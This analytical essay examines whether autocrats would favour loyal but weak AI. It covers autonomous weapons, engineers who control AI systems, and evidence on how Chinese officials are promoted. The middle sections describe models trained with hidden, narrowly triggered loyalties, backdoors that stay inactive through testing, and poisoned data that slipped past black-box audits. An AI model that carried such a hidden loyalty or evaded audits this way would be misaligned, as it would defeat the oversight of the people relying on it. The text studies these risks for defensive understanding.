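Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval, made a version of this argument before the current AI boom. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) called such weapons "perfect tools of repression" for autocrats. It argued that even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to shoot their own people, and that robots would not. An article by Human Rights Watch (2012) gave the example of a failed communist coup in Moscow in the last months of the Soviet Union, when troops would not fire on the crowds.

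*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that AI could slowly erode human influence over society, describes two ways security forces restrain a government. They can overthrow it or stand aside while others do, so it is risky for a government to harm the groups it recruits them from. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations. Automation would weaken both restraints. It might also let a government predict unrest and stop it before protesters could put real pressure on the authorities.

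In a 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Heather Roff based the case on the theory that a leader survives by rewarding a "winning coalition", the supporters he cannot do without. Her argument does not rely on soldiers' consciences. The people who carry out repression expect pay and status, and they may abandon a ruler who stops providing them. Weapons linked to facial recognition and online monitoring could find and attack opponents and would not need to be rewarded. A ruler who had them might even stop rewarding his coalition and keep it in line by intimidation. In the worked example, too, the largest saving from a loyal machine comes from not having to pay wages.

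Roff expected autocracies that could not build such weapons to buy them, legally or on the black market, and to want them mainly for use at home. She considered the objection that rulers will always need large institutions, and therefore people who want rewards. She replied that every system of terror so far has depended on "fickle humans", so history is a poor guide to a system that does not depend on them. She conceded that people might eventually rise up against automated repression. She thought the outcome would depend on the type of regime, its technology and its access to natural resources or foreign aid, but that a few successes would be enough to attract imitators.

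A reader of Roff's post pointed out that a ruler would benefit well before machines could replace his security forces entirely. Even if riot-control robots still needed human operators, there could be fewer operators than the police they replaced, and they could work in a handful of buildings where supervisors recorded everything they did. A few armed loyalists could then guard many unarmed operators. The technology in this scenario can be much less capable than in Forethought's, because the robots do not have to make the decisions. The ruler would still have to trust some people, though fewer than before.

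Obedient machines could also help a ruler by holding their fire. In a reply to Human Rights Watch's campaign, the Washington think tank CNAS (2012) argued that a robot that cannot fear for its life or depart from its orders might follow strict rules on the use of force more exactly than a soldier. A frightened infantryman at a checkpoint may shoot at an approaching car by mistake. Unplanned killings by nervous police can turn a small protest into a large one. Roff's reader likewise suggested that robots could rely more on nonlethal force, because they need less protection than officers, and so give the opposition fewer powerful symbols.

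Machines that never refuse orders would help a ruler more if his soldiers often refused orders. Tom Malinowski, then Human Rights Watch's Washington director, argued that autonomous weapons would give dictators such as Syria's Bashar al-Assad "an army that would never refuse an order". In *Tom Malinowski Responds on Autonomous Lethal Systems*, the law professors Anderson and Waxman (2012) replied that Assad did not need sophisticated robots to kill civilians. They also doubted that his commanders' morals would determine whether he used his chemical weapons.

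Their reply weakens the argument for regimes like Assad's, which choose their most important troops from a trusted family or sect. Such a ruler already has people who will shoot, so he would gain less from machines than a ruler whose conscripts come from the same towns as the protesters. But Malinowski noted in a further letter, which Wittes (2013) published in *Tom Malinowski Ups the Game in Lawfare's Discussion of Killer Robots*, that even reliable troops may change sides later. He also thought that only the major industrialised countries would be able to mass-produce such weapons for the foreseeable future, in which case most dictators would have to import them.

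A ruler who makes disobedience impossible also loses some protection against his own mistakes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that human control was necessary to avoid a worldwide nuclear war, and asks whether AI in charge of dangerous weapons could allow the same kind of human disobedience. An officer who ignores an order based on a false alarm may save the ruler who gave it, but an obedient AI system would carry out the order unless its developers had trained it to question orders that looked mistaken.

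### Loyalty without punishment or reward

The main objection to this view is that a ruler cannot secure a machine's loyalty by any of the usual means. *Algorithmic A-Legality* points out that he can neither inspire nor threaten it. Strong states rely on people who will make sacrifices for the nation or the party, and an AI system can only simulate such devotion. Human Rights Watch similarly argued in *Losing Humanity* that the threat of punishment could not influence a robot unless the robot understood that it would be punished.

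But a ruler needs punishments and rewards only because his subordinates want things that conflict with his interests. If engineers can train a system that has no aims of its own, he needs neither. He also doesn't need the system to feel loyal, as long as it does what he wants when his position is in danger.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts that authoritarian governments will try to align AI with their values, then find that the technology develops in ways they cannot foresee or correct. The disagreement is therefore about whether training works, and the inability to punish AI matters only if training fails. In that case, a ruler cannot frighten the system into line as he could a general he had misjudged, so he has to rely on the off-switch and on limits to the system's autonomy and access.

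Training may not have to work perfectly, because human advisers are unreliable too. In the worked example, the enemy can afford to bribe the human vizier about 15% of the time. If a machine with perfect judgement failed to pass on its warnings equally often, the dictator would be no more likely to fall and would save the vizier's wage. If he cared only about his average payoff, he would prefer the human only once the machine failed more than about two-thirds of the time, though at that failure rate his chance of losing power would be about 40%.

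This comparison makes the AI look safer than it is if its failures are not random. Copies of one system share its weaknesses, so an enemy who finds a weakness can exploit it in every copy at a time of their choosing. Forethought warns that if the same AI designs most of a country's military systems, those systems may share enough vulnerabilities for an attacker to disable or capture many of them at once. Human guards can also defect together, but plotters usually have to win over many of them first, and anyone they approach might report the plot.

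An obedient system may also be easy to deceive. Forethought notes that AI systems will by default have less information about their circumstances than people do, so someone could mislead them about recent events. Plotters might tell a guard system that the ruler has died and that they now command it. If the system accepted this, its loyalty to the ruler's office would lead it to help them. A more capable system would have a better chance of detecting the lie, for instance by checking other sources. Even a ruler who trusts the training therefore has a reason to want more capability, including for a simple job like guarding a door.

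Obedience is also hard to test, because nobody can fully rehearse a coup or an uprising. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), the political scientist Jon Lindsay recalls a similar dispute over the Reagan administration's plan for an automated missile defence. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel because he thought the system's software could not be made reliable. Engineers would have to guess what enemy weapons would look like, could never test the system under realistic conditions and would have no time to repair it during an attack. Modern AI handles situations its designers did not foresee much better than the software Parnas was discussing, but a ruler would still be relying on a system whose loyalty he had seen only in tests.

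Parnas also observed that ordinary military software became reliable because programmers kept fixing it in the field, sometimes after flying out to a ship by helicopter. Lindsay argues more generally that people who expect machines simply to replace soldiers overlook the human work that automation creates. Cars replaced horse-drawn carriages, but they needed roads, petrol stations and mechanics. A ruler who replaced a regiment with machines would have fewer soldiers to worry about, but he would depend on technicians to maintain and update the machines.

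## The view that the loyalty problem moves to the people around the machine

An AI system that follows its instructions perfectly can still help bring down a ruler if someone else gives the instructions. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky makes this case in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), drawing on an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier. They argue that a dictator who automates his state comes to depend on a small group of engineers whose work is too technical for him to judge. They call the engineers "digital praetorians", after the guard that protected Rome's emperors and later auctioned off the empire.

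An enemy who cannot bribe the machine can still try to bribe its engineer. An engineer who reads an excellent machine's warnings before the ruler does knows as much as the best-informed adviser in Egorov and Sonin's model, who could be bought with the smallest bribe. The better the machine's judgement, the more safely the engineer can betray the ruler, so the ruler again faces a trade-off between loyalty and competence, even though the machine has no motives of its own.

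### Who can redirect an obedient machine

The people who train a model can plant a hidden loyalty in it, which every copy inherits. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, worry about employees recruited by a foreign intelligence service but, like Forethought, think that executives deserve particular scrutiny. An executive can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. A ruling party with a strong AI industry still faces this problem, since even China's leading models come from private companies such as DeepSeek.

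Whoever runs the computers that host a model can slow it down or switch it off at a bad moment, and may be able to replace the approved model with an altered copy. The host could do all this without knowing how the original was trained. In Abu Dhabi, the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre that the Emirates' automation plans rely on. Gunitsky points out that they will do so under American law.

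Operators, who run a system from day to day, can betray a ruler by doing very little. In June 2023 Vladimir Putin depended on his security services for news of the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin's march on Moscow. Gunitsky imagines a future ruler who gets such news from software that sorts intercepted messages and camera feeds. Engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could let the software's alerts arrive a few hours late. The delay would be hard to punish even if the ruler survived, because it would look like a technical fault.

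Operators may not even be state employees. *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance*, a July 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy, describes how the Chinese Communist Party hires corporations to watch online opinion and spot trouble before it spreads.

A supplier can withhold updates, repairs or credit. *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (Bencherif, 2026) reports that eleven African governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, much of it supplied by Chinese firms or financed by Chinese banks. Vendors may also exaggerate how reliable their products are, as Anastasopoulos and Lian observe, and the buyer then has a worse system than he thinks.

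The supplier's own government may also interfere. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. In response, Anthropic shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A ministry that relied on those models would have lost access even if it had no dispute with Anthropic or the US government.

Gunitsky thinks regimes already understand how much they need their technicians. When computer specialists began leaving Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Kremlin offered them subsidised mortgages and exemptions from conscription instead of threatening them. But Russia also had ordinary economic reasons to keep its programmers, so this is only weak evidence that it feared depending on them.

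### Loyalties that inspection can miss

Inspectors can easily find a general political slant in a model by asking it repeatedly about sensitive subjects. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, can stay inactive throughout testing. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a model that works for a secret patron in many different situations and adapts to avoid discovery. In 2026 they judged that models could not yet do this but might soon be able to.

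In their account, a backdoor differs from this kind of scheming mainly in how capable the model is. The same tampering that gives a weak model a crude bias might make a strong one scheme skillfully. A ruler who suspects someone has tampered with his systems therefore has a reason to prefer weak ones.

Inspectors can miss a hidden loyalty because they can test a model in only some of the situations in which it will be used. Programmers can read the instructions in ordinary software, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters that nobody wrote by hand. If the loyalty affects that behaviour only in rare circumstances, such as a struggle over the succession, the model may pass every test its inspectors think of.

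In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how hard it is to detect a narrow loyalty. They trained three sizes of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, to favour one politician in harmful ways, but only in particular circumstances. Each model showed the loyalty in about 70% of conversations that recreated those circumstances and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians. In ordinary use, the models behaved almost exactly as before.

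Auditors then questioned the models using five standard techniques, without looking inside them. They found nothing when they did not know whom the models favoured, even if they knew what triggered the loyalty. When they knew the politician's name, their best result was finding the loyalty in 17% of attempts with one technique on one model, and some techniques still found nothing.

Checking the training data worked better. When planted examples made up an eighth of the data, an AI monitor gave its highest concern rating to seven of 100 sampled examples, and five of those were planted. When they made up about 3%, one of the three it rated highest was planted. These numbers are small, but one suspicious example is enough to start an investigation. More sophisticated attacks may still defeat this check. Banerjee and Aarne cite one that got past an AI checker even though researchers had told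 the checker exactly how the attack worked.

A ruler also needs access to the training data in order to check it. A government that rents a model or downloads an open-weight one usually doesn't get that data. A ruler who buys from abroad may therefore lose the check that worked best in these experiments.

Lamerton and Roger's models were small, and the auditors did not use methods that examine a model's internal workings, though such methods have detected other backdoors. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in conversations unlike those the models were trained on, and a plotter would want it to be more dependable before risking his life on it.

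A suspicious ruler probably has one advantage over these auditors, a list of suspects. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each possible beneficiary in each plausible situation, but the number of trials grows quickly. With 50 suspects, 100 situations and 20 trials of each combination, his inspectors would need 100,000 trials, and they would still miss a beneficiary who was not on the list.

A model may also treat people differently without anyone planning it. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that a DeepSeek model wrote code with far more flaws for users who seemed connected to groups Beijing considers sensitive, such as Uyghurs and Tibetans. Philenews' *Πώς η AI γίνεται εργαλείο πολιτικής προπαγάνδας*, a column in Greek, treats this as a sign that AI could become a political weapon. The result does not show whether anyone intended the difference, but a foreign ministry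 using the model would have reason to worry either way.

### The red codes in Henan

People can also turn a system to their own purposes without altering it. In June 2022, depositors of several rural banks in Henan were travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand savings that the banks would not release. Chang and Luo (2022) reported in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* that some of them saw their health codes turn red when they scanned in at the main railway station. The China scholar Patricia Thornton writes that the red codes kept them from leaving the station.

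Two senior members of Zhengzhou's Covid command, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, decided to issue the red codes and instructed three other people to carry it out, according to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. The codes went to 1,317 depositors. Global Times' *Authority in C.China Henan cites 'switch of systems'* adds that the officials acted without authorisation and had a data company make the change. Local staff blamed a database error, and staff on the city's public hotline told the Global Times that the city had not issued the codes.

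China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* recounts that Zhengzhou's discipline authorities began investigating after depositors complained online and to journalists. On 22 June the authorities announced that they had punished all five people. The Star's *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) describes the offence as deliberate.

The punishments did not restore trust in the codes. In early July some depositors' codes turned red again, which the authorities attributed to a change of computer systems. Many turned green as soon as their owners phoned the city's hotline, which made people more suspicious, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022).

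On 7 December 2022, Beijing announced its most sweeping relaxation of Covid controls since the pandemic began. Anastasopoulos and Lian present the Henan scandal as one of the grievances that built up before the nationwide protests of November 2022, but they also mention economic strain, so the scandal was at most one cause among several. China's 2025 guidance on government AI urges local offices to use the same systems as their superiors, which could make similar abuses easier to notice.

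The health code did what its operators told it to do, and they were using it for a purpose that Beijing had not approved, so more obedient software would have made no difference. A more capable system might have recognised that healthy depositors' codes were turning red, and refused the order or alerted someone higher up. Instead, the abuse came to light because its victims complained in public, which China's censors often prevent.

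However, the officials were trying to prevent a protest, which Beijing rewards officials for doing. They were not threatening the party's rule. The case is good evidence that local officials can easily misuse a control system, but much weaker evidence that they would use one to overthrow a ruler.

### From an alert to an arrest

A ruler may still depend on his police even if nobody has captured his AI system. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, grants that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance but argues that "seeing is not enforcing". The "last mile" is the step from detecting an opponent to acting against him. Autocrats still need people for this step, and those people can shirk, disobey or change sides.

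Some depositors in Henan managed to protest despite the red codes, and Thornton writes that local police and a crowd of white-shirted thugs beat many of them, sending dozens to hospital. Iran installed AI cameras after the protests that began in 2022 to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women went on breaking it. When millions of people protested in January 2026, the regime relied on live ammunition and foreign militias to survive. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that more than 30,000 people may have died.

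A ruler might use AI to watch his enforcers too. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) argues that governments can now merge records once kept in separate systems, which lets them find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. This would make shirking more dangerous, but the ruler would still need people to arrest disloyal police officers.

Officials may also resist being watched. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began abandoning it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, who objected because it was apparently effective.

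The last-mile problem can also affect which AI a ruler chooses. If his police are too few or too unreliable to act on the warnings they already get, a better surveillance system will add little, and he may settle for a cheap one.

### When capture favours a weaker system

The earlier example of the dictator and the loyal machine can show how much risk of capture a ruler should accept. The calculation is an illustration and does not come from Egorov and Sonin.

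Compare a machine that has perfect judgement (θ = 1) with one that sounds the alarm every time (θ = 0). Suppose the enemy is more likely to control the better machine, and let s be the difference between the two probabilities. A machine under the enemy's control works normally until a strong enemy appears, and then gives no warning.

The better machine saves the ruler the cost of precautions, C, whenever the enemy is weak, which is worth (1 − q)C on average. If the enemy is strong and no warning comes, the ruler loses Y − C, which is what he would have kept after paying for precautions. The extra risk therefore costs him qs(Y − C), and he should choose the better machine only if

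s < (1 − q)C / [q(Y − C)]

With the earlier figures, this gives (0.4 × 8) / (0.6 × 22), or about 0.24. The ruler should accept the better machine unless it is more than about 24 percentage points more likely than the worse one to fall into the enemy's hands. At that limit, the better machine raises his chance of losing power by about 15 percentage points. A ruler who cares more about survival than about his average payoff would tolerate a smaller increase.

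| Change to the example | Largest extra risk of capture worth accepting |
|---|---|
| None | 24 points |
| Power is worth 60 instead of 30 | 10 points |
| Precautions cost 4 instead of 8 | 10 points |
| The enemy is strong 80% of the time instead of 60% | 9 points |
| The enemy is strong 40% of the time instead of 60% | 55 points |

Here the ruler cannot pay for more loyalty, so he becomes more cautious when power is worth more to him, as he does in Egorov and Sonin's later model.

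Even on this view, the ruler should not generally choose a mediocre machine. If the risk of capture rises in proportion to competence, he does best with either the most competent machine or the least competent. He should choose one in between only if the risk rises faster at high levels of competence, which could happen if his own engineers can build a decent system but only a foreign company can supply an excellent one.

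It is also unclear whether more capable systems are easier to capture. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned malicious behaviour faster from small amounts of poisoned data. But the loyalty Lamerton and Roger planted took hold about equally well in all three model sizes they tried, and a handful of city officials captured the health code, which was a simple system.

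A more capable AI may even reduce the number of people a ruler has to trust. Gunitsky assumes that AI will need human engineers for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent researcher who disagrees. Banerjee and Aarne report that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used AI to write all of his code contributions in December 2025. If AI takes over maintenance as well, the ruler will have fewer technicians to fear but will still depend on whoever trained the AI that replaced them.

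### What a ruler can do about it

A ruler who fears foreign leverage can insist on domestic suppliers, and Chinese orders to replace foreign AI tools are an example. Like filling an army's key posts from a trusted family, this can sacrifice competence for loyalty. Russia has developed its own language models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, but the technology expert Alexander Isavnin considers them inferior to American and Chinese models, according to Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026). If he is right, a state that uses them accepts less capable AI because it distrusts foreign suppliers, and it may not fear capable AI itself.

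Domestic suppliers also have domestic allies. Gunitsky notes that rulers have long hired foreign guards because foreigners have no local following or relatives in rival factions. The Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion. Renting American AI could protect the Emirates' rulers from a palace coup in the same way, although OpenAI, unlike the Varangians, answers to a foreign superpower.

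Dividing custody of the model protects against both kinds of supplier. One agency could hold the model, another could approve changes to it, and a third could keep records that the other two cannot alter. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and digital signatures that would reveal whether someone had swapped the model. A plotter would then have to win over several agencies, just as a plotter in Hafez al-Asad's Syria would have had to win over several security services.

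This arrangement causes delay and gives each agency the power to obstruct. If a ruler faced a coup, one disloyal official could block an urgent order. The ruler could avoid this by keeping a personal override, but anyone who stole it would control everything.

Running several rival systems is closest to Quinlivan's parallel armies. In the example above, the ruler should choose the weak system if the enemy has a 30% chance of capturing an excellent one and no chance of capturing the weak one. But if he buys two excellent systems and acts on a warning from either, the enemy has to capture both. If the captures are independent, the chance of that is 9%, which is below the 24% limit.

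The two systems may not be independent. Two companies may build on the same open-weight model or train on the same tampered data, so the second system would add little protection, whereas a second army at least consists of different soldiers. If the two systems disagree, a ruler who cannot judge the technical evidence has to ask an expert which one to trust.

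## Do autocrats pass over able officials? Evidence from provinces and ministries

The main precedent for predicting that rulers will keep AI weak is their supposed habit of avoiding able officials. Political scientists have looked for a trade-off between loyalty and competence in officials' careers, especially in China, where many people hold comparable posts and official channels publish their career histories.

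A ruler who doesn't reward ability isn't necessarily avoiding able officials. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a candidate can lose the job because he is too able. A ruler who promotes old colleagues and ignores economic results is doing something different, since those colleagues may be as able as anyone else. Most research tests only whether good results help an official's career, and a finding that they don't help doesn't show that ability hurts him.

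### Growth and connections in China

Each of China's 31 provinces has a party secretary and a governor, who ranks below the secretary and runs the government. Some scholars argue that the party promotes those whose provinces grow fastest, and others that top leaders promote their own followers. Examples of patronage are easy to find. Jiang Zemin, who became party leader in 1989, brought his associates from Shanghai into national office. His successor, Hu Jintao, favoured people from the Communist Youth League. By the time Hu handed over to Xi Jinping, about a third of the Politburo, the party's executive body, had ties to Hu and the League, according to Su and Tao (2024), in *Meritocracy or Patronage?*

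Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, looked for a general pattern among members of the Central Committee, the larger body below the Politburo, from 1982 to 2002. They measured competence by economic growth, and loyalty by whether an official shared a workplace, home region or college with the party's general secretary. Officials with such ties ranked higher, while growth made no difference. The main weakness is that they compared different people, and an ambitious or charming official may both find a patron and rise without the patron's help.

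In *Political Selection in China*, Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2014) found that growth does matter for promotion, but mainly for officials with connections. They followed 187 provincial leaders who held office between 1993 and 2009, and measured competence by growth in the province's gross domestic product (GDP). They called a leader connected if he and a current member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top seven or nine leaders, had once worked in the same branch of the party or government at the same time.

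In an average year, 7% of the leaders were promoted. When provincial growth was one standard deviation higher, a connected leader's chance of promotion rose by 5.3 percentage points more than an unconnected leader's. Connected leaders were still unlikely to be promoted if their provinces grew slowly.

Jia and colleagues explain this with a model in which loyalty makes ability more valuable. Top leaders benefit from an able colleague only while they stay in power, and a loyal colleague makes that more likely. Promoting someone is worth

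p(R + ηa)

to them, where p is their chance of keeping power, R is the value of office, a is their estimate of the candidate's ability, and η is how much they care about ability. Suppose, for illustration, that they keep power with probability 0.95 if they promote a connected official and 0.80 if they promote an unconnected one. An extra unit of ability is then worth 0.95η in the connected official and 0.80η in the other, which is a difference of about 19%. The model also allows for able officials being more dangerous. A similar result then holds unless growth is extremely high or low, as long as connections reduce the danger enough.

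Su and Tao doubt that economic growth helps provincial leaders win promotion at all. Their data cover every provincial party secretary and governor from 1978 to 2020. They compared each province's growth with that of other provinces in the same year, and measured loyalty by whether an official had worked with the dominant leader of the time (Deng Xiaoping, Jiang, Hu or Xi). To separate the effect of connections from that of personality, they compared each official with himself at different times. For example, when Hu took over from Jiang, an official who had once worked with Hu gained a patron at the top without becoming more able. Gaining a patron this way improved an official's chances of promotion, but faster growth did not, in either boom years or slow ones. Shared birthplaces and colleges brought no lasting advantage.

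This method is a weak test of the trade-off because comparing an official with himself removes everything about him that stays the same, including his basic ability. Su and Tao acknowledge that it tests only for rewards to effort and to changing local conditions. They still argue that autocratic rulers tend to shun competent leaders, but they would have found the same result if rulers promoted able friends and ignored annual growth.

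In the study by Jia and colleagues, only 25 of the 187 officials gained or lost a connection while in office, and comparing the same official with and without a connection gave inconclusive results. The main finding therefore depends on comparing different officials, though it held up when the researchers accounted for many other differences between them.

Some of the disagreement may come from the years each team chose. According to Su and Tao's review of earlier research, Sheng (2022) found that growth helped provincial leaders win promotion only in Jiang's era, which makes up more than half of the period Jia and colleagues studied. Li and Zhou (2005) also found that growth helped provincial leaders win promotion, but this often-cited result disappeared when Tao and other colleagues corrected errors in the data.

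### Appointments under Xi

Xi Jinping has probably given loyalty even more weight relative to ability. In 2021 the party's personnel chief, Chen Xi, wrote in the People's Daily that loyalty was the most important quality in a candidate, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Communist Party is looking for a new generation of leaders*. Chen also wrote that he wanted the best talent, but his article is limited evidence of a change because a personnel chief would be expected to praise both qualities.

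The appointments are better evidence. Most members of the Standing Committee that Xi formed in 2022 would not have risen so far under the party's earlier promotion norms. Even among his known allies, Xi did not choose those with strong credentials. These choices come closer to passing over able people than anything in the provincial data, but they concern only seven men, and credentials measure experience and seniority better than they measure ability.

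Choi, Givens and MacDonald (2021) studied provincial leaders from 1989 to 2018 and found that ties to the top leader helped them win promotion under Xi but not under Jiang or Hu Jintao. Economic growth didn't help under any of the three. Su and Tao found that ties helped under all four leaders they studied, while Sheng found that they helped only under Hu Yaobang, who led the party in the 1980s. Because these findings conflict, it is hard to say how unusual Xi is, although he has promoted his own followers among provincial leaders more successfully than Jiang or Hu Jintao did.

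Most officials have too little contact with Xi to show him personal loyalty. Asia Society's *How Will the Next Generation of Chinese Leaders Reconcile Effective Governance* says that most lower-level officials, including most of those born in the 1970s, have had no chance to build ties with him. They depend on other powerful people, such as Premier Li Qiang or Xi's wife, Peng Liyuan. This generation is now reaching provincial office. Liu Jie and Wei Tao, both born in 1970, became governors of Zhejiang in December 2024 and Guangxi in July 2025, respectively. Their promotions may therefore strengthen factions led by people just below Xi, and Asia Society expects intense competition among those factions through 2028.

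### Votes in Russia and performance in Nazi Germany

The Kremlin took control of appointing Russia's governors in 2004 but still needed them to deliver votes for United Russia, the ruling party. Reuter and Robertson (2012), in *Subnational Appointments in Authoritarian Regimes*, studied which governors it kept, measuring competence by how well a region's economy did. They found that governors' chances of keeping their jobs depended more on the votes they delivered than on economic results.

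Votes are an imperfect sign of loyalty, since delivering them also takes organisation and skill. Martin's *Moscow Must Pay* gives the example of Vladimir Chub, who had governed the Rostov region since 1991 and won his last direct election in 2001 with 79% of the vote. A governor with that much local power is both an able subordinate and a possible rival. If the Kremlin kept governors like him because they could win elections, it was rewarding competence at a job it valued. Vote totals also depend on fraud and on how easily officials can pressure a region's voters, so they are a poor measure of either loyalty or competence.

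Rochlitz (2016), using his own data on governors' appointments, argues that the preference for votes in effect penalised governors who concentrated on their region's economy. He thinks the long-term damage could destabilise a regime, especially where officials keep outdated industries alive for political reasons. *Do Authoritarian Elections Help the Poor?* (Beazer and Reuter 2019) describes a similar problem in Russian cities, where national leaders overlook poor local government as long as officials bring in votes. A ruler who rewards officials for votes can therefore end up with bad administrators even if he does not fear good ones.

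Later appointments fit the trade-off better. The Kremlin has increasingly chosen governors with few ties to the regions they run. This may weaken its ability to mobilise votes, according to a policy memo from the research network PONARS Eurasia. But an outsider has no local following to turn against Moscow, so the Kremlin may have accepted worse election results in exchange for more control.

What a regime rewards can also change over time. In *Performance and Promotions in an Autocracy*, Aaskoven and Nyrup (2021) followed the careers of the Gauleiter, the Nazi Party's regional leaders, from 1936 to 1944. They argue that how much a regime rewards economic performance depends on its strategic goals and how well it can monitor subordinates. They measured competence by regional economic performance. But only a few dozen men held the post at any time, and nearly all were long-standing party members.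 Their careers can show how the regime chose among loyal men, but they provide little evidence about whether it would have passed over a more talented man for being disloyal.

### What growth and old workplaces measure

Zhao Ziyang's career shows how hard it is to sort officials into the loyal and the able. Zhao rose from provincial office to lead the party, then fell from power in 1989 after breaking with Deng over the Tiananmen protests. Jia and colleagues suggest that the break might be related to his having been promoted for his ability, while Su and Tao call him one of Deng's most important protégés. Researchers disagree about Zhao even though he is one of the best-known politicians in modern China, and they will have more trouble classifying hundreds of obscure officials.

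Loyalty is especially hard to measure because officials have reason to fake it. Researchers infer it from shared workplaces, home towns or colleges, but Jia and colleagues point out that people who once worked together are not necessarily loyal to each other. A former boss also knows how good his old subordinates are, so he may promote them for their ability.

Jia and colleagues tested this explanation. They found that growth mattered more for connected officials, when it should have mattered less if patrons just knew more about their old colleagues' ability and so had less need for growth figures. They also considered whether patrons can interpret growth in an old colleague's province better because they hear more about conditions there. That advantage should shrink as a leader spends longer in office and his record becomes clearer, but they found no sign of this. Growth and connections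 also reinforced each other more when the provincial leader was much younger than his patron and so less likely to be a rival. Loyalty fits these results best, but nobody observed it directly.

Political ties can also hurt an official's career. Fisman and colleagues (2020), in Su and Tao's summary, found that Central Committee members did worse if they shared a home town or college with Politburo members, almost the reverse of what Shih and colleagues reported. *Elite Selection in an Autocracy* (Bielefeld and Mohr, 2023) studies East German politicians who had met in Nazi prisons, and finds that these ties, too, could hurt a career. Prison ties are a cleaner measure because prisoners do not choose their cellmates to advance their careers. A ruler may distrust officials who are close to one another, even if each seems loyal to him.

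An official may also be loyal to a patron within the leadership rather than to the ruler. Jia and colleagues describe how the naval commander Li Zuopeng stayed loyal to his patron, Lin Biao, during Lin's struggle with Mao Zedong. A study could correctly count Li as connected to the leadership, but that connection made him no safer for Mao. Their model avoids this problem by treating the Standing Committee as a single decision-maker, which it probably is not.

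Competence is easier to measure, but the measures are poor. Provincial leaders have a reason to exaggerate growth when their careers depend on it, although the national statistics bureau checks their totals and runs its own surveys. Jia and colleagues also compared GDP growth with growth in night-time light seen from satellites, which is harder to fake. After they allowed for lasting differences between provinces and nationwide changes each year, the correlation was only about 0.1, where 1 would be a perfect match. Night lights are a rough measure too, so the weak correlation does not prove that officials made up the figures.

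Even honest figures owe a lot to luck. In the model, growth is the sum of a leader's ability and chance events. For each extra point of growth, the party should raise its estimate of his ability by

h = σₐ / (σₐ + σ_ε)

where σₐ is the variance of ability and σ_ε the variance of luck. If luck varies three times as much as ability, h is 0.25, and a leader whose province grows four points faster looks only one point more able. A party that cared a great deal about ability would still respond weakly to growth, and a researcher could mistake its caution for indifference.

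Patrons can also raise growth by sending money to their followers' provinces, although Jia and colleagues found no evidence of this. The party does not judge officials by growth alone. Su and Tao explain that work achievements are one of five parts of an official's appraisal. They add that colleagues and superiors decide the rating subjectively, and that no rule ties the rating to promotion.

The dangerous adviser in Egorov and Sonin's model is good at judging whether the ruler's enemies will win. A governor who attracts factories to his province may not have that ability, so studies of growth provide little evidence of how rulers treat the ability that, in the model, they should fear most.

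### The pattern by rank

Landry, Lü and Duan (2018) compared counties, cities and provinces between 1999 and 2007. They measured competence by growth in GDP and tax revenue, and loyalty by whether an official had worked with the party secretary one level above. According to Su and Tao's summary, good results helped county leaders but hurt provincial party secretaries.

Chen and Kung (2016) also found that growth helped county party secretaries win promotion, and Zeng and Wong (2021) found the same for leaders of cities and counties. In a study of cities and provinces, Chen and Kung (2019) found that growth helped mayors and governors but not party secretaries. The table lists these results, as Su and Tao report them, alongside those for higher ranks.

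| Officials | Study and years covered | Did economic results help? | Did ties help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| County leaders | Landry and colleagues, 1999–2007 | Yes | Yes, for party secretaries |
| County party secretaries | Chen and Kung, 1999–2008 | Yes | Yes |
| City and county leaders | Zeng and Wong, 1997–2016 | Yes | Not tested |
| City and provincial leaders | Chen and Kung, 2004–2016 | Only for mayors and governors | No |
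| Provincial party secretaries | Landry and colleagues, 1999–2007 | No, they hurt | Yes |
| Provincial leaders | Jia and colleagues, 1993–2009 | Mainly for connected leaders | Mainly for leaders with high growth |
| Provincial leaders | Su and Tao, 1978–2020 | No | Yes |
| Central Committee members | Shih and colleagues, 1982–2002 | No | Yes |

Performance seems to count for more in the counties than near the top, but ties help at both levels. The comparison by Landry and colleagues is the strongest evidence, because they applied the same method at every level. Their negative result for provincial party secretaries is also the only one in the table in which competence appears to harm a career. But it depends on few promotions, because the data cover only 31 provinces over nine years.

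Fear of being removed would explain the pattern. A promoted provincial leader becomes a close colleague of the people who promoted him and could help remove them, while a county leader has little chance of threatening anyone in Beijing. *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* (2016) notes that struggles inside the party pose the greatest risks to senior officials, who expect their followers to fight for them. Reliable followers are therefore most valuable at the top.

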